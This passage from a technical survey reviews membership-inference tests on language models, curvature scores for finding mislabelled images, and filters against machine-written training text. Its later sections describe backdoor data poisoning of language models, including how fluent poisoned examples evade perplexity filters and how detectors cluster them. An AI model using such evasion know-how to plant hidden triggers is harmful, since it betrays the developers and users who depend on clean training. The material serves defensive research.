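This doesn't show that members differ from non-members. If a model generalised perfectly, the same quantity would be just as low on unseen data from the same source, so only overfitting can produce a difference. The derivation also assumes continuous data. Zhang and colleagues checked it on an image generator by changing single pixels in training photographs, and found that the originals were more probable than the altered versions. But changing a pixel would likely make an unseen photograph less probable too, and they report results only for training images.

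Kwak and Kim (2026), in *Gap-K%*, measure the distance to the peak more directly. Their token score is

gⱼ = (ℓⱼ − log-probability of the likeliest token) / σⱼ

which is zero for the likeliest token and negative for all others. In the three-token example, the values are 0, −1.40 and −2.51. They reason that training corrects a model most strongly when it gives a high probability to a wrong token, so such confident mistakes should be rarer in training texts. The program averages the scores over three to six neighbouring tokens and then takes the mean of the lowest 20%.

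Averaging neighbouring tokens mattered more than the new token score. On Pythia-12B, Min-K%++ had an AUROC of 0.726. Replacing its token score with the distance from the most likely token gave 0.723, averaging neighbouring tokens gave 0.738, and doing both gave 0.748. When Kwak and Kim shuffled the tokens before averaging, most of the gain disappeared, which suggests that the signal extends over phrases.

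Their results on two benchmarks, both with the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, show how much depends on the test data:

| Test data | Plain loss | Neighbourhood | Min-K% | Min-K%++ | Gap-K% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (64-token texts) | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| MIMIR: Wikipedia | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| MIMIR: web pages | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| MIMIR: PubMed articles | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
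| MIMIR: GitHub code | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

On MIMIR, scores differ less between methods than between papers reporting on the same method. For Pythia-12B on Wikipedia, Kwak and Kim report 0.586 for Gap-K% and 0.579 for Min-K%++, but Zhang and colleagues had reported 0.611 for Min-K%++.

### Membership or date?

WikiMIA and MIMIR both include Wikipedia articles, but their non-members differ. WikiMIA uses articles about recent events, written after the models were trained. MIMIR uses articles from the held-out part of the Pile, the public collection used to train the Pythia models, so its members and non-members come from the same source and period.

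In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) created the MIMIR benchmark and ran five tests on models with up to 12 billion parameters. Except on GitHub code, no test reached an AUROC of 0.6. For the largest model on the Pile as a whole, the neighbourhood comparison and plain loss both scored 0.51, and a comparison with the best reference model they could find scored 0.56.

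They identify two main causes. One is that pretraining goes through an enormous collection only about once, which leaves little trace of any single text. In their tests, the AUROC rose steadily with each extra pass over the same data. The number of passes also explains much of the contrast with the fine-tuning experiments.

The other cause is that the non-members overlap with the training data. About 33% of the seven-word sequences in the Wikipedia non-members also occur in the training data, as do 41% of those in the PubMed non-members. A held-out article may quote the same sources and use the same stock phrases as hundreds of training articles, so in a sense the model was trained on much of it. Tests did better on non-members with less overlap.

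Critics of WikiMIA argue that the tests detect a text's date. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) checked this directly by treating Wikipedia articles from the Pile's held-out set as suspected members and comparing them with articles written after 2023. Neither group was in the training data, yet the tests separated them. On random subsets of the Pile, where dates couldn't help separate members from non-members, the AUROC of Min-K% varied between 0.4 and 0.7.

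Results on WikiMIA's paraphrased version also suggest that the scores reflect a text's date. After ChatGPT reworded the 32-token texts, the average AUROC of Min-K%++ fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. A test that depended on exact wording should have lost much more. The model might have learned the facts and so find any account of them predictable, but for recent events, whether it learned them again depends mainly on the date.

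Newer methods that score very well on such benchmarks need the same scrutiny. In *From Unfamiliar to Familiar*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how training on a text would change a model's weights and fed the patterns in those changes to a classifier. The method reached an AUROC of 0.92 with Pythia-6.9B on WikiMIA, compared with 0.70 for Min-K%++. But a classifier trained on labelled members and non-members can learn any difference between the two groups, including the dates of the texts.

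The poor results on MIMIR could also be due to weak tests. Hayes and Shumailov (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, examined this with LiRA, one of the strongest known tests, which compares the target model with many specially trained reference models. Their models had up to a billion parameters, and the training data totaled more than 20 billion tokens of web text. LiRA beat chance on pretrained models, so near-chance results aren't inevitable, but its AUROC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. An outsider who can't train dozens of large models should expect a lower AUROC.

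The most recent results are still close to chance (an AUROC of 0.5) for most kinds of text. In *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), the highest AUROC that Min-K%++ reached on any tested model was 0.60 for MIMIR's Wikipedia articles, 0.54 for web pages and 0.55 for PubMed articles. Only GitHub code, at 0.82, was clearly detectable.

### Testing many texts together

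In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) accept the critics' points that single-text tests mostly fail on large language models and that many apparent successes came from flawed test data. But they argue that the tests work, despite the weak signal in each text, when a tester combines the scores of many paragraphs to judge a document, or of many documents to judge a collection.

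If scores follow bell curves, an AUROC of 0.55 means that the average score of members is about 0.18 standard deviations higher than that of non-members. Averaging the scores of 100 independent texts makes that gap ten times as large relative to the remaining noise, which raises the AUROC to about 0.90. A newspaper with thousands of articles could therefore find out whether they were in the training data, even if the writer of a single article couldn't.

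Pooling magnifies any bias in the same way. If the newspaper compared its old articles with new ones, and the difference in date alone shifted scores by 0.18 standard deviations, pooling 100 articles would again give an AUROC of 0.90, even if none of them had been in the training data. The comparison texts must therefore match the suspected ones in date, subject and style. Unpublished articles from the same years would be suitable, but few publishers have enough of them.

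Researchers also disagree about what should count as a member. Duan and colleagues changed a small fraction of the tokens in training texts and found that the tests then classified them as non-members, often more confidently than real non-members. Those classifications are correct if only exact copies count as members. But a patient still loses her privacy if her record leaks with two words changed, and a copyright holder would be unlikely to accept the edited version as a different work. Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) found in *What Really is a Member?* that the tests remain unreliable even when near-copies count as members.

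### Generated or memorised?

A high score can't distinguish text that a model generated from text that it memorised if the score rises for both. *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* states the shared assumption that the measure should be higher around training examples and generated text than around unseen human writing.

*Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* gives a theoretical reason. In an idealised case, the best possible statistic is the same for both tasks:

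Λ(x) = probability of x under the model / probability of x in human writing

This is the standard likelihood-ratio test for detecting generated text. The proof for membership assumes a model with unlimited capacity that fits its training data perfectly, so it gives each text a probability equal to its share of the training set. Suppose a text occurs once among a million training texts, and its probability in human writing is one in a billion. Then Λ is 1,000, which means the training set is a thousand times as likely to contain one copy if someone deliberately included the text as if the whole set was drawn at random.

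The assumption is extreme, because a model that fitted its training data this perfectly could only generate copies of training texts, so generated and memorised text would be identical. Real models usually make about one pass over their data and produce mostly new sentences. The paper acknowledges that other statistics may work better for such models.

Its experiments are more informative. The researchers ran seven membership tests, five text detectors and several simple baselines on both tasks, using MIMIR for membership and RAID for generated text. The methods' rankings on the two tasks had a correlation of about 0.7, and the detector Binoculars came first on both. The membership ranking depends on small differences because MIMIR's results are so close to chance, but the overlap is still hard to dismiss. One exception was a test that divides a text's surprise by its compressed size, which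 ranked much lower at detecting generated text than at testing membership.

If a program always picks the most likely token and the tester has the prompt, Gap-K% gives every token of the output a score of exactly 0. That is the highest possible score, so the test would classify the output as training data even if nobody had ever written it before.

A weaker version of the problem affects all scores based on the difference between a token's log-probability and its expected value. That difference averages zero over a model's unaltered samples, and also over its training data once training has converged. Unseen human text should average below zero if the model has overfitted, and both kinds of test can look for that gap, but the average can't separate training text from unaltered samples. Individual memorised texts can score far higher, as *Alice in Wonderland* did under Llama.

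Two further measurements might distinguish memorised text from generated text. The first is to edit the text and score it again. A memorised text should lose its signal after a few changes, because training affects the exact wording most. Generated text keeps its signal longer, as DetectGPT's simulated-editing experiment showed. Duan and colleagues' results on edited training texts seem to support the idea, but their tests could hardly recognise the unedited training texts either, and the edits may just have made the texts less natural.

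The second is to score the text with another model that wasn't trained on it. Generated text often scores high under other models too, which is why surrogate detectors work, whereas a memorised text should score high only under the model that memorised it. Fu and colleagues' reference model should be especially suitable because it is trained on the target's own output. It should therefore give a high score to text resembling that output, which the test then subtracts. But their experiments include only human-written texts, so they don't show whether this happens.

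A proper experiment would use one model to score unseen human texts, training texts and generated texts on the same subjects, then repeat the scoring after edits and with a second model. None of these studies makes that comparison. Famous passages would remain difficult even in this experiment, because it would be hard to find a second model that wasn't trained on them.

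## Can it find mislabelled, poisoned or machine-written training examples?

Curvature is good at finding randomly mislabelled images, but there is almost no direct evidence that it finds poisoned text. Detectors of machine-written text can improve a training set, although the best evidence for this comes from methods that don't use curvature.

The score should behave differently for each kind of anomaly. A wrong label conflicts with the examples around it, so a network's predictions have to change sharply near that example to fit it. A poisoned text can look ordinary until a model trains on it, after which the model assigns it an unusually high probability. A machine-written document usually gets an unusually high probability even before the model trains on it.

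### Mislabelled and unusual images

*Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (Garg, Ravikumar and Roy, 2023) measures how sharply an image classifier's loss curves as the pixels of a training image change, with the weights fixed during each measurement. The loss is minus the log-probability that the classifier gives to the image's label.

Let H be the Hessian of this loss with respect to the pixels. DetectGPT's derivation uses the trace of H, in which upward and downward curvature cancel. If the loss curves by +3 in one direction and −3 in another, the trace is 0. Garg and colleagues use the trace of H², which adds the squares and gives 18:

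tr(H²) = E[|Hv|²]

Each entry of v is +1 or −1 with equal probability. In the earlier example of Hutchinson's estimator, H had −2 and −4 on the diagonal and 1 in the other two places. |Hv|² is then 10 when the two entries of v agree and 34 when they differ. The average is 22, which is the sum of the squares of all four entries of H.

The program never builds H, which would have more than nine million entries for a small colour photograph. It calculates the gradient of the loss at the image, moves every pixel up or down by h = 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculates the gradient again:

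Hv ≈ [∇L(x + hv) − ∇L(x)] / h

It does this for ten random choices of v and averages the results over all epochs (passes through the training data). A constant slope gives the same gradient at both points, so it cancels. Because the steps are also tiny and pixel values vary continuously, this score is much closer to curvature in the calculus sense than DetectGPT's score is.

A classifier with one input and two labels shows why a wrong label should score high. If it gives the recorded label probability p, and the log-odds of that label change with slope m as the input varies, the second derivative of the loss is

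m² p(1 − p)

A handwritten 7 labelled "1" sits among thousands of correctly labelled 7s, so the network can fit it only by changing its output within a short distance, which requires a large m. The other factor, p(1 − p), falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to 0.0099 at p = 0.99, so the curvature shrinks once the network is confident, even if the label is wrong. The score therefore averages curvature over training. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, average curvature grew until the network began to overfit at around epoch 20, and then shrank.

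To test the score, Garg and colleagues randomly changed 1% to 10% of the labels and trained a network on the altered data. They compared curvature with Confident Learning, a standard method that flags a label if models trained without that example assign the label a low probability. The table gives AUROCs for detecting the changed labels.

| Labels changed | Digits (MNIST), curvature | Digits, Confident Learning | CIFAR-10, curvature | CIFAR-10, Confident Learning | CIFAR-100, curvature | CIFAR-100, Confident Learning |
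|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.974 | 0.924 | 0.909 | 0.831 |
| 4% | 0.999 | 0.991 | 0.955 | 0.934 | 0.883 | 0.853 |
| 10% | 0.999 | 0.989 | 0.929 | 0.934 | 0.843 | 0.846 |

Curvature is clearly better when errors are rare, but its advantage over Confident Learning on photographs disappears by the time 10% of labels are wrong. Even with an AUROC of 0.974, a person would still have many images to check. If the scores for correct and wrong labels followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 1% of the correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images would flag 495 of them, along with about 330 of the 500 mislabelled images.

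Many of those correctly labelled images would be unusual ones. Among the clothing pictures in another dataset, uncommon handbags and dark, low-contrast garments had high curvature. Deleting such images would leave the network with fewer examples of the kinds that are already difficult for it to classify, so curvature is better for choosing images to inspect than for filtering them automatically.

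Inspecting the highest-curvature examples can reveal conflicting labels. When Garg and colleagues trained without weight decay, a penalty that discourages memorisation, 36 of the 60 highest-curvature images in CIFAR-100 belonged to duplicate pairs with different labels. So did 45 of the top 100 in ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The formula above suggests that this happens because identical pictures with different labels keep the network's prediction near an even split, where p(1 − p) is largest, and nearly identical ones require the prediction to change very steeply between them. With weight decay, the highest-curvature images included only a few of these pairs. Garg and colleagues recommend using curvature alongside other checks and don't claim that it is the best way to find wrong labels.

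### Curvature, memorisation and privacy

Garg and colleagues interpret high curvature as a sign that the network has memorised an example. They compared their scores with memorisation scores that Feldman and Zhang obtained by training thousands of models on different parts of the data. The cosine similarity was 0.82 for CIFAR-100 and 0.72 for ImageNet. These figures are hard to judge without a baseline, because any two lists of positive numbers have a cosine similarity above zero. Two long, unrelated lists of numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 would reach 0.75. The baseline would be lower for real scores, most of which are close to zero.

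Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links*, offer a theoretical reason for the connection. They define the memorisation of an example as the difference that its presence in the training data makes to the chance of predicting its label. If a network gives an image its recorded label in 95% of training runs that include the image and 30% of those that leave it out, the memorisation is 0.65. For a loss between 0 and L, their main theorem is

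|memorisation| ≤ (average curvature at the example, in models trained without it) / L + c

The theorem sets only an upper limit on memorisation, so high curvature doesn't show that an example was memorised. Low curvature would rule out strong memorisation if c were small, but it probably isn't. One of its terms is about 4mγ/L, where m is the number of training examples and γ limits the gap between the average loss on training data and on new data. With 50,000 images, a γ of 0.01 and an L of 10, that term alone is 200. Memorisation can never exceed 1, so the limit is too loose to use, though the theorem still gives a reason to look for a trend.

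Ravikumar and colleagues found this trend in their experiments. They sorted images into 50 groups by memorisation score, and the highest curvature in each group rose with the score roughly in a straight line, though less so at the extremes. However, the theorem concerns the trace of H, while the experiments measured the trace of H², and the two can rank images differently. An image with curvatures of 1, 1, 1 and 1 in four directions has the same trace of H as one with 4, 0, 0 and 0, but the trace of H² is 4 for the first and 16 for the second.

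Two further theorems concern training with differential privacy. Under a privacy parameter ε, leaving out one example changes the probability of any training result by a factor of at most e^ε. Memorisation then can't exceed 1 − e^(−ε), which is 0.10 for ε = 0.1 and 0.63 for ε = 1. A limit on average curvature also contains the term 1 − e^(−ε). The curvature experiments used values of ε from 5 to 100, over which this term only rises from 0.993 to 1, so the close fit that the paper reports must come mostly from a separate curve fitted to the loss. The theorems suggest that strongly private training would make curvature less useful for cleaning a dataset, since the network could no longer memorise wrong labels.

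In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that curvature can track memorisation on average without ranking individual examples. They trained image generators on between 128 and 10,240 pictures, applied the same squared-Hessian measure to the training loss, and looked for copies of training pictures among 10,000 generated ones.

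Average curvature over the training pictures rose as the generator copied more of them, but the rise began before copying increased sharply. On the face pictures, the point where curvature at held-out and training pictures began to diverge was a better sign of the onset. Once copying was heavy, a picture's curvature didn't predict how many copies of it the generator made. At the onset, though, copied pictures had higher curvature on average than the others, so curvature gives some information about individual pictures.

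For single pictures, Sule and colleagues propose comparing models trained with and without the picture. They prove a bound on the difference in loss that depends partly on the curvature of the model trained without it. They checked this on ten heavily copied pictures at each of two dataset sizes, and the match broke down late in training. They call the bound a plausibility argument and describe their evidence, from two datasets, as narrow. A copied picture isn't the same as a mislabelled one, so these results don't contradict the label tests, but they do undermine the idea that high curvature identifies the examples a model will reproduce.

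### A DetectGPT-style test for labels

*NoiseGPT* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applies DetectGPT's comparison to pairs of images and labels. The scoring model is a pretrained language model that also accepts images. The program gives it one correct and one incorrect example, then shows it an image and prompts it to say whether the label is true or false. The program records the probability of the answer. It then replaces some of the model's internal tokens for the image with tokens from another picture, prompts the model again, and repeats this ten times.

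The score is the original probability minus the average probability after the replacements, divided by the standard deviation. A low score makes the label suspicious. Suppose the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.90 for a picture of a cat, and replacing tokens lowers this to 0.70 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The score is 2.0. If the picture shows a dog instead, the probability of "cat" might start at 0.20 and average 0.21 after the replacements, with a standard deviation of 0.08, for a score of −0.1.

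Wang and colleagues attribute this to correct pairs sitting at a smooth peak of the model's probability. A simpler explanation is that mixing in another picture removes evidence for a correct label, while a wrong label had little evidence to begin with. As with DetectGPT, the edits have a preferred direction, so a drop in probability doesn't establish curvature. Testing the original probability alone would show how much the replacements add.

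| Dataset | Source of the wrong labels | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, three versions | Human annotators | 0.83–0.85 |
| CIFAR-100N | Human annotators | 0.79 |
| WebVision | Random changes | 0.89 |
| ImageNet | Random changes | 0.93 |

The human errors were harder to find than the random ones. A plausible reason is that people confuse similar classes, whereas a random change can label a cat as a lorry, though the datasets differ in other ways too. Garg and colleagues also used random label changes, so their AUROCs may overstate how well curvature finds annotators' mistakes.

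NoiseGPT also replaces suspicious labels, choosing among candidates from CLIP, another pretrained model. Wang and colleagues then trained classifiers on the corrected data. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with M-correction, a training method designed to tolerate wrong labels.

| Wrong labels before | Wrong labels after | Accuracy without NoiseGPT | Accuracy with NoiseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.4% | 93.7% | 89.2% |
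| 50% | 13.6% | 92.0% | 93.7% |
| 80% | 19.3% | 87.6% | 92.6% |
| 90% | 24.4% | 68.7% | 91.5% |

The correction greatly improved the classifier when most labels were wrong, but made it worse when 20% were wrong, even though it removed more than half of those errors. The remaining errors are probably plausible ones, and training is less robust to these than to random errors. Part of the gain at high error rates comes from what the two pretrained models had already learned.

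These experiments all used images. Input loss curvature could be measured for text by adding small amounts of noise to the numbers that represent each word, as Fu and colleagues did for membership tests, but the studies above did not try this on labelled text. Other methods already work on such text. In *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels*, Dang, Nguyen and Inoue (2025) studied film reviews with wrong sentiment labels and found that a trained network's internal representation of such a review often resembles its representations of reviews from the true class. Their method finds an example's nearest neighbours in a small reference set and counts how many have the same label as the example. In their tests, it outperformed methods based on confidence and on gradients.

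### Poisoned text that looks strange

A poisoned example is one that an attacker plants in the training data to make the model misbehave in chosen circumstances, often when a particular word or subject appears. Very few studies have directly tested curvature scores on such text, and none of the studies in this section runs DetectGPT or Fast-DetectGPT on it. The closest evidence comes from filters based on perplexity or loss.

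In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020), Wallace, Zhao and colleagues planted 50 poisoned examples in the training data of a sentiment classifier. Many contained phrases that weren't fluent English, so the researchers ranked all 6,970 training sentences by their perplexity under GPT-2, from highest to lowest. The top 622, about 9% of the data, included 18 of the 50 poisoned examples, compared with the four or five expected in a random sample of that size. A person checking those 622 would read about 35 sentences for every poisoned one found, and would still miss the other 32.

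The main obstacle was that ordinary film reviews also contain complicated, improbable sentences. Wallace and colleagues quote one that begins "appropriately cynical social commentary aside". Conditional curvature might do better here, because it allows for how hard each position is to predict. Garbled text should be more surprising than expected and so score low, whereas machine-written text tends to score high.

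A different filter found 42 of the 50 poisoned examples after 1,555 inspections. It compared the classifier's internal representations of the training sentences with those of test sentences containing the attacker's phrase. The defender had to know the phrase already, and it is usually hard to discover.

### Oddballness, a rival score for unusual tokens

Graliński, Staruch and Jurkiewicz (2024), in *Oddballness*, offer another way to correct raw probability. They point out that every deal in bridge is extremely improbable, yet no deal is surprising, because all the alternatives are just as improbable. Their score for a token with probability pᵢ adds up how much more probable the other candidates are:

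oddballness = Σⱼ max(0, pⱼ − pᵢ)

The most likely token always scores 0, and an impossible one would score 1. In the kettle example, where the endings had probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, "boil" scores 0 and "sing" scores 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6. A token with a probability of 0.01 scores 0.98 if the only alternative has a probability of 0.99, but 0 if it is one of a hundred equally likely tokens.

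Like conditional curvature, oddballness compares a token with the model's alternatives, but its value always lies between 0 and 1. Because it can't exceed 1, a single typo can't outweigh the rest of a passage. It also can't fall below 0, so it can't single out unusually predictable text. It is therefore suitable for finding individual errors but not for recognising machine-written text.

Graliński and colleagues tested oddballness on finding grammatical errors in learners' writing, not on filtering training data. They measured performance with F0.5, which combines the share of flagged words that are errors with the share of errors found, and gives more weight to the first. With the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral, oddballness beat plain probability on all six datasets. The score rose from 41.9 to 46.6 for Czech and from 31.4 to 36.7 for German, but only from 34.4 to 35.9 on one English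 set. The best classifier trained specifically for that English set reached 72.9.

The best thresholds for oddballness were also more consistent across the six datasets, ranging from 0.79 to 0.95, while those for probability differed by a factor of 50. This consistency would help someone filtering a mixed collection without labelled examples for each part of it.

### Poisoned text that looks ordinary

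Scoring text for strange wording cannot identify poisoned examples written in normal sentences. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, tested this with two filters that treat improbable text as suspicious. The first scored each input with GPT-2, which had not been trained on the data. The second scored each expected output with the target model after two epochs of training on the poisoned data.

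| Dataset | Median perplexity, clean inputs | Median perplexity, poisoned inputs | AUROC before training (inputs) | AUROC after training (outputs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 24.7 | 20.7 | 0.414 | 0.029 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 233.1 | 59.0 | 0.098 | 0.000 |
| Open-ended questions | 92.4 | 34.8 | 0.084 | 0.000 |

All the AUROCs are below 0.5, so the poisoned examples tended to be more probable than the clean ones in every comparison. At a 5% false positive rate, the perplexity filter caught 2.8% of the poison in the first dataset and none in the other two. After training, reversing the test would have separated poisoned from clean outputs almost perfectly. The researchers note that filtering in this direction may help.

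The AUROCs before and after training have different causes. Before training, the model has not been exposed to the attack, but a poisoned input can still be more or less predictable than average because of its subject or format. After training, each poisoned example makes the others easier to predict because they all train the same behaviour, while a clean question still needs its own answer. A randomly mislabelled example does not become easier to predict in this way, because its label conflicts with those of similar examples. Input loss curvature might miss consistent poison for the same reason, since curvature is low where a network quickly becomes confident.

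Reversing the filter isn't a complete defence, because easy clean examples also have low loss. A defender who doesn't know what kind of poison to expect would have to inspect the examples with the lowest and highest loss. The study ran each configuration only once, and its results don't establish that other kinds of poison would be as easy to separate.

The defender's choice of curvature score would also matter. Suppose a trained model gives every token of a 20-token poisoned response a probability of 0.99, with one alternative at 0.01. The loss is only 0.01 per token, low enough to stand out. But the expected surprise is also low, at 0.056 per token, so Fast-DetectGPT's score is an ordinary 0.45. DetectGPT's score should be much higher, because any rewording would replace near-certain tokens with improbable ones. For short responses, a perturbation test after training therefore looks more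 promising than conditional curvature, although this still needs an experiment.

Some newer detectors look for the shared behaviour directly. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that first flags examples whose responses differ greatly from a reference model's, then groups the flagged responses by vocabulary. Poisoned responses form tight clusters because they resemble one another, while clean ones remain scattered. On two translation datasets and one question-answering dataset, this method was more accurate than earlier detectors, and models trained on the filtered data performed better.

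All these methods need the training examples. *ToxScreen* (2026), a collection of about 800 deliberately compromised models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, covers cases where an auditor has only the finished model. The attacker may have deleted the poisoned data, and the auditor may have no clean model for comparison. An auditor in this position has no training examples to rank and has to search for the trigger in the model's behaviour.

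### Machine-written documents

Developers may also want to filter out machine-written documents, because language models trained repeatedly on text from earlier models can produce less diverse and lower-quality output, a process known as model collapse. The filter should score documents before training, using a separate model. Machine-written text should then have a high curvature score if its generator favoured likely tokens. Scoring with the trained model would make human and machine-written text harder to distinguish, because training raises the likelihood of the human documents too.

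*Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) provides the strongest evidence that detection can help. Its method resamples the training data using a detector's predictions, rather than deleting suspected documents. This prevented collapse in both models tested, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, under a range of decoding settings. When the pool contained equal amounts of human and machine text, the resampled data produced a better model than the human text alone. Machine text is therefore not always harmful, and a filter doesn't need to remove all of it.

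The same study found that decoding settings affect how later models collapse. Sampling only likely tokens can make their output repetitive, while unrestricted sampling can make it verbose and unlike human writing. A curvature filter should catch text from restricted sampling much more easily, since unrestricted sampling weakens or removes the signal. It could therefore protect a model from repetition but let through the text that leads to verbose, unnatural output.

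A detector's error rates also limit how clean a filtered collection can be. Suppose half of a million documents are machine-written. If a detector catches 60% of them and wrongly flags 1% of human documents, the filtered collection would still be 29% machine-written. On text from GPT-5 and other recent models, Fast-DetectGPT caught about 30% of machine-written documents and wrongly flagged 12.5% of human ones. At those rates, the filtered collection would be 44% machine-written, and the filter would have discarded 62,500 human documents. Losing a document does less harm than wrongly accusing a student, so developers can accept more false positives than schools can. But the filter would disproportionately remove formulaic human prose, which is the most likely to look machine-written.

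*No Model Required* (2026) gives a reason to doubt filters based on a model's own probabilities. It examines surplexity filtering, an established method that selects documents using the next-token probabilities of the model in training. Earlier work had shown that this method delays collapse, as measured by the model's own entropy and perplexity. The 2026 study measured the text's diversity independently and found that filtering by log-probability did not preserve it. When a filter is judged by the same probabilities it uses to select text, it can score well while the text gets worse.

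The alternative in *No Model Required* uses no language model. It estimates a text's entropy from how much of it repeats earlier passages. At each position, the program finds the longest stretch starting there that has already occurred in the text. The entropy per character is roughly the base-2 logarithm of the text's length, divided by the average match length. For a text of 1,000 characters, an average match of 5 characters gives about 2 bits per character, and an average of 10 gives about 1 bit. Filtering on this estimate preserved diversity.

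Filtering by the wrong criterion can also do harm. *No Model Required* cites a 2024 experiment in which keeping only linguistically acceptable sentences made collapse worse. One likely reason is that such a filter favours conventional wording, which collapsing models already overproduce. A curvature filter instead removes the most predictable text, but its effect on a trained model still needs testing.

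In the table below, "before" means that the scoring model has not trained on the examples in question.

| Kind of anomaly | Scoring model | Expected sign | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled or unusual image | Classifier, during training | High input loss curvature | Strong for random label errors, weaker for human ones |
| Mislabelled image | Pretrained image-and-text model, before | Low perturbation score | Moderate |
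| Poisoned text with strange wording | Language model, before | Low likelihood and low curvature score | Weak for likelihood, none for curvature |
| Poisoned text with ordinary wording | Language model, before | No reliable sign | One study, of perplexity only |
| Poisoned text with ordinary wording | Target model, after | High likelihood and probably a high perturbation score | One study, of loss only |
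| Machine-written document | Separate language model, before | High curvature score | Mixed for detection, indirect for filtering |
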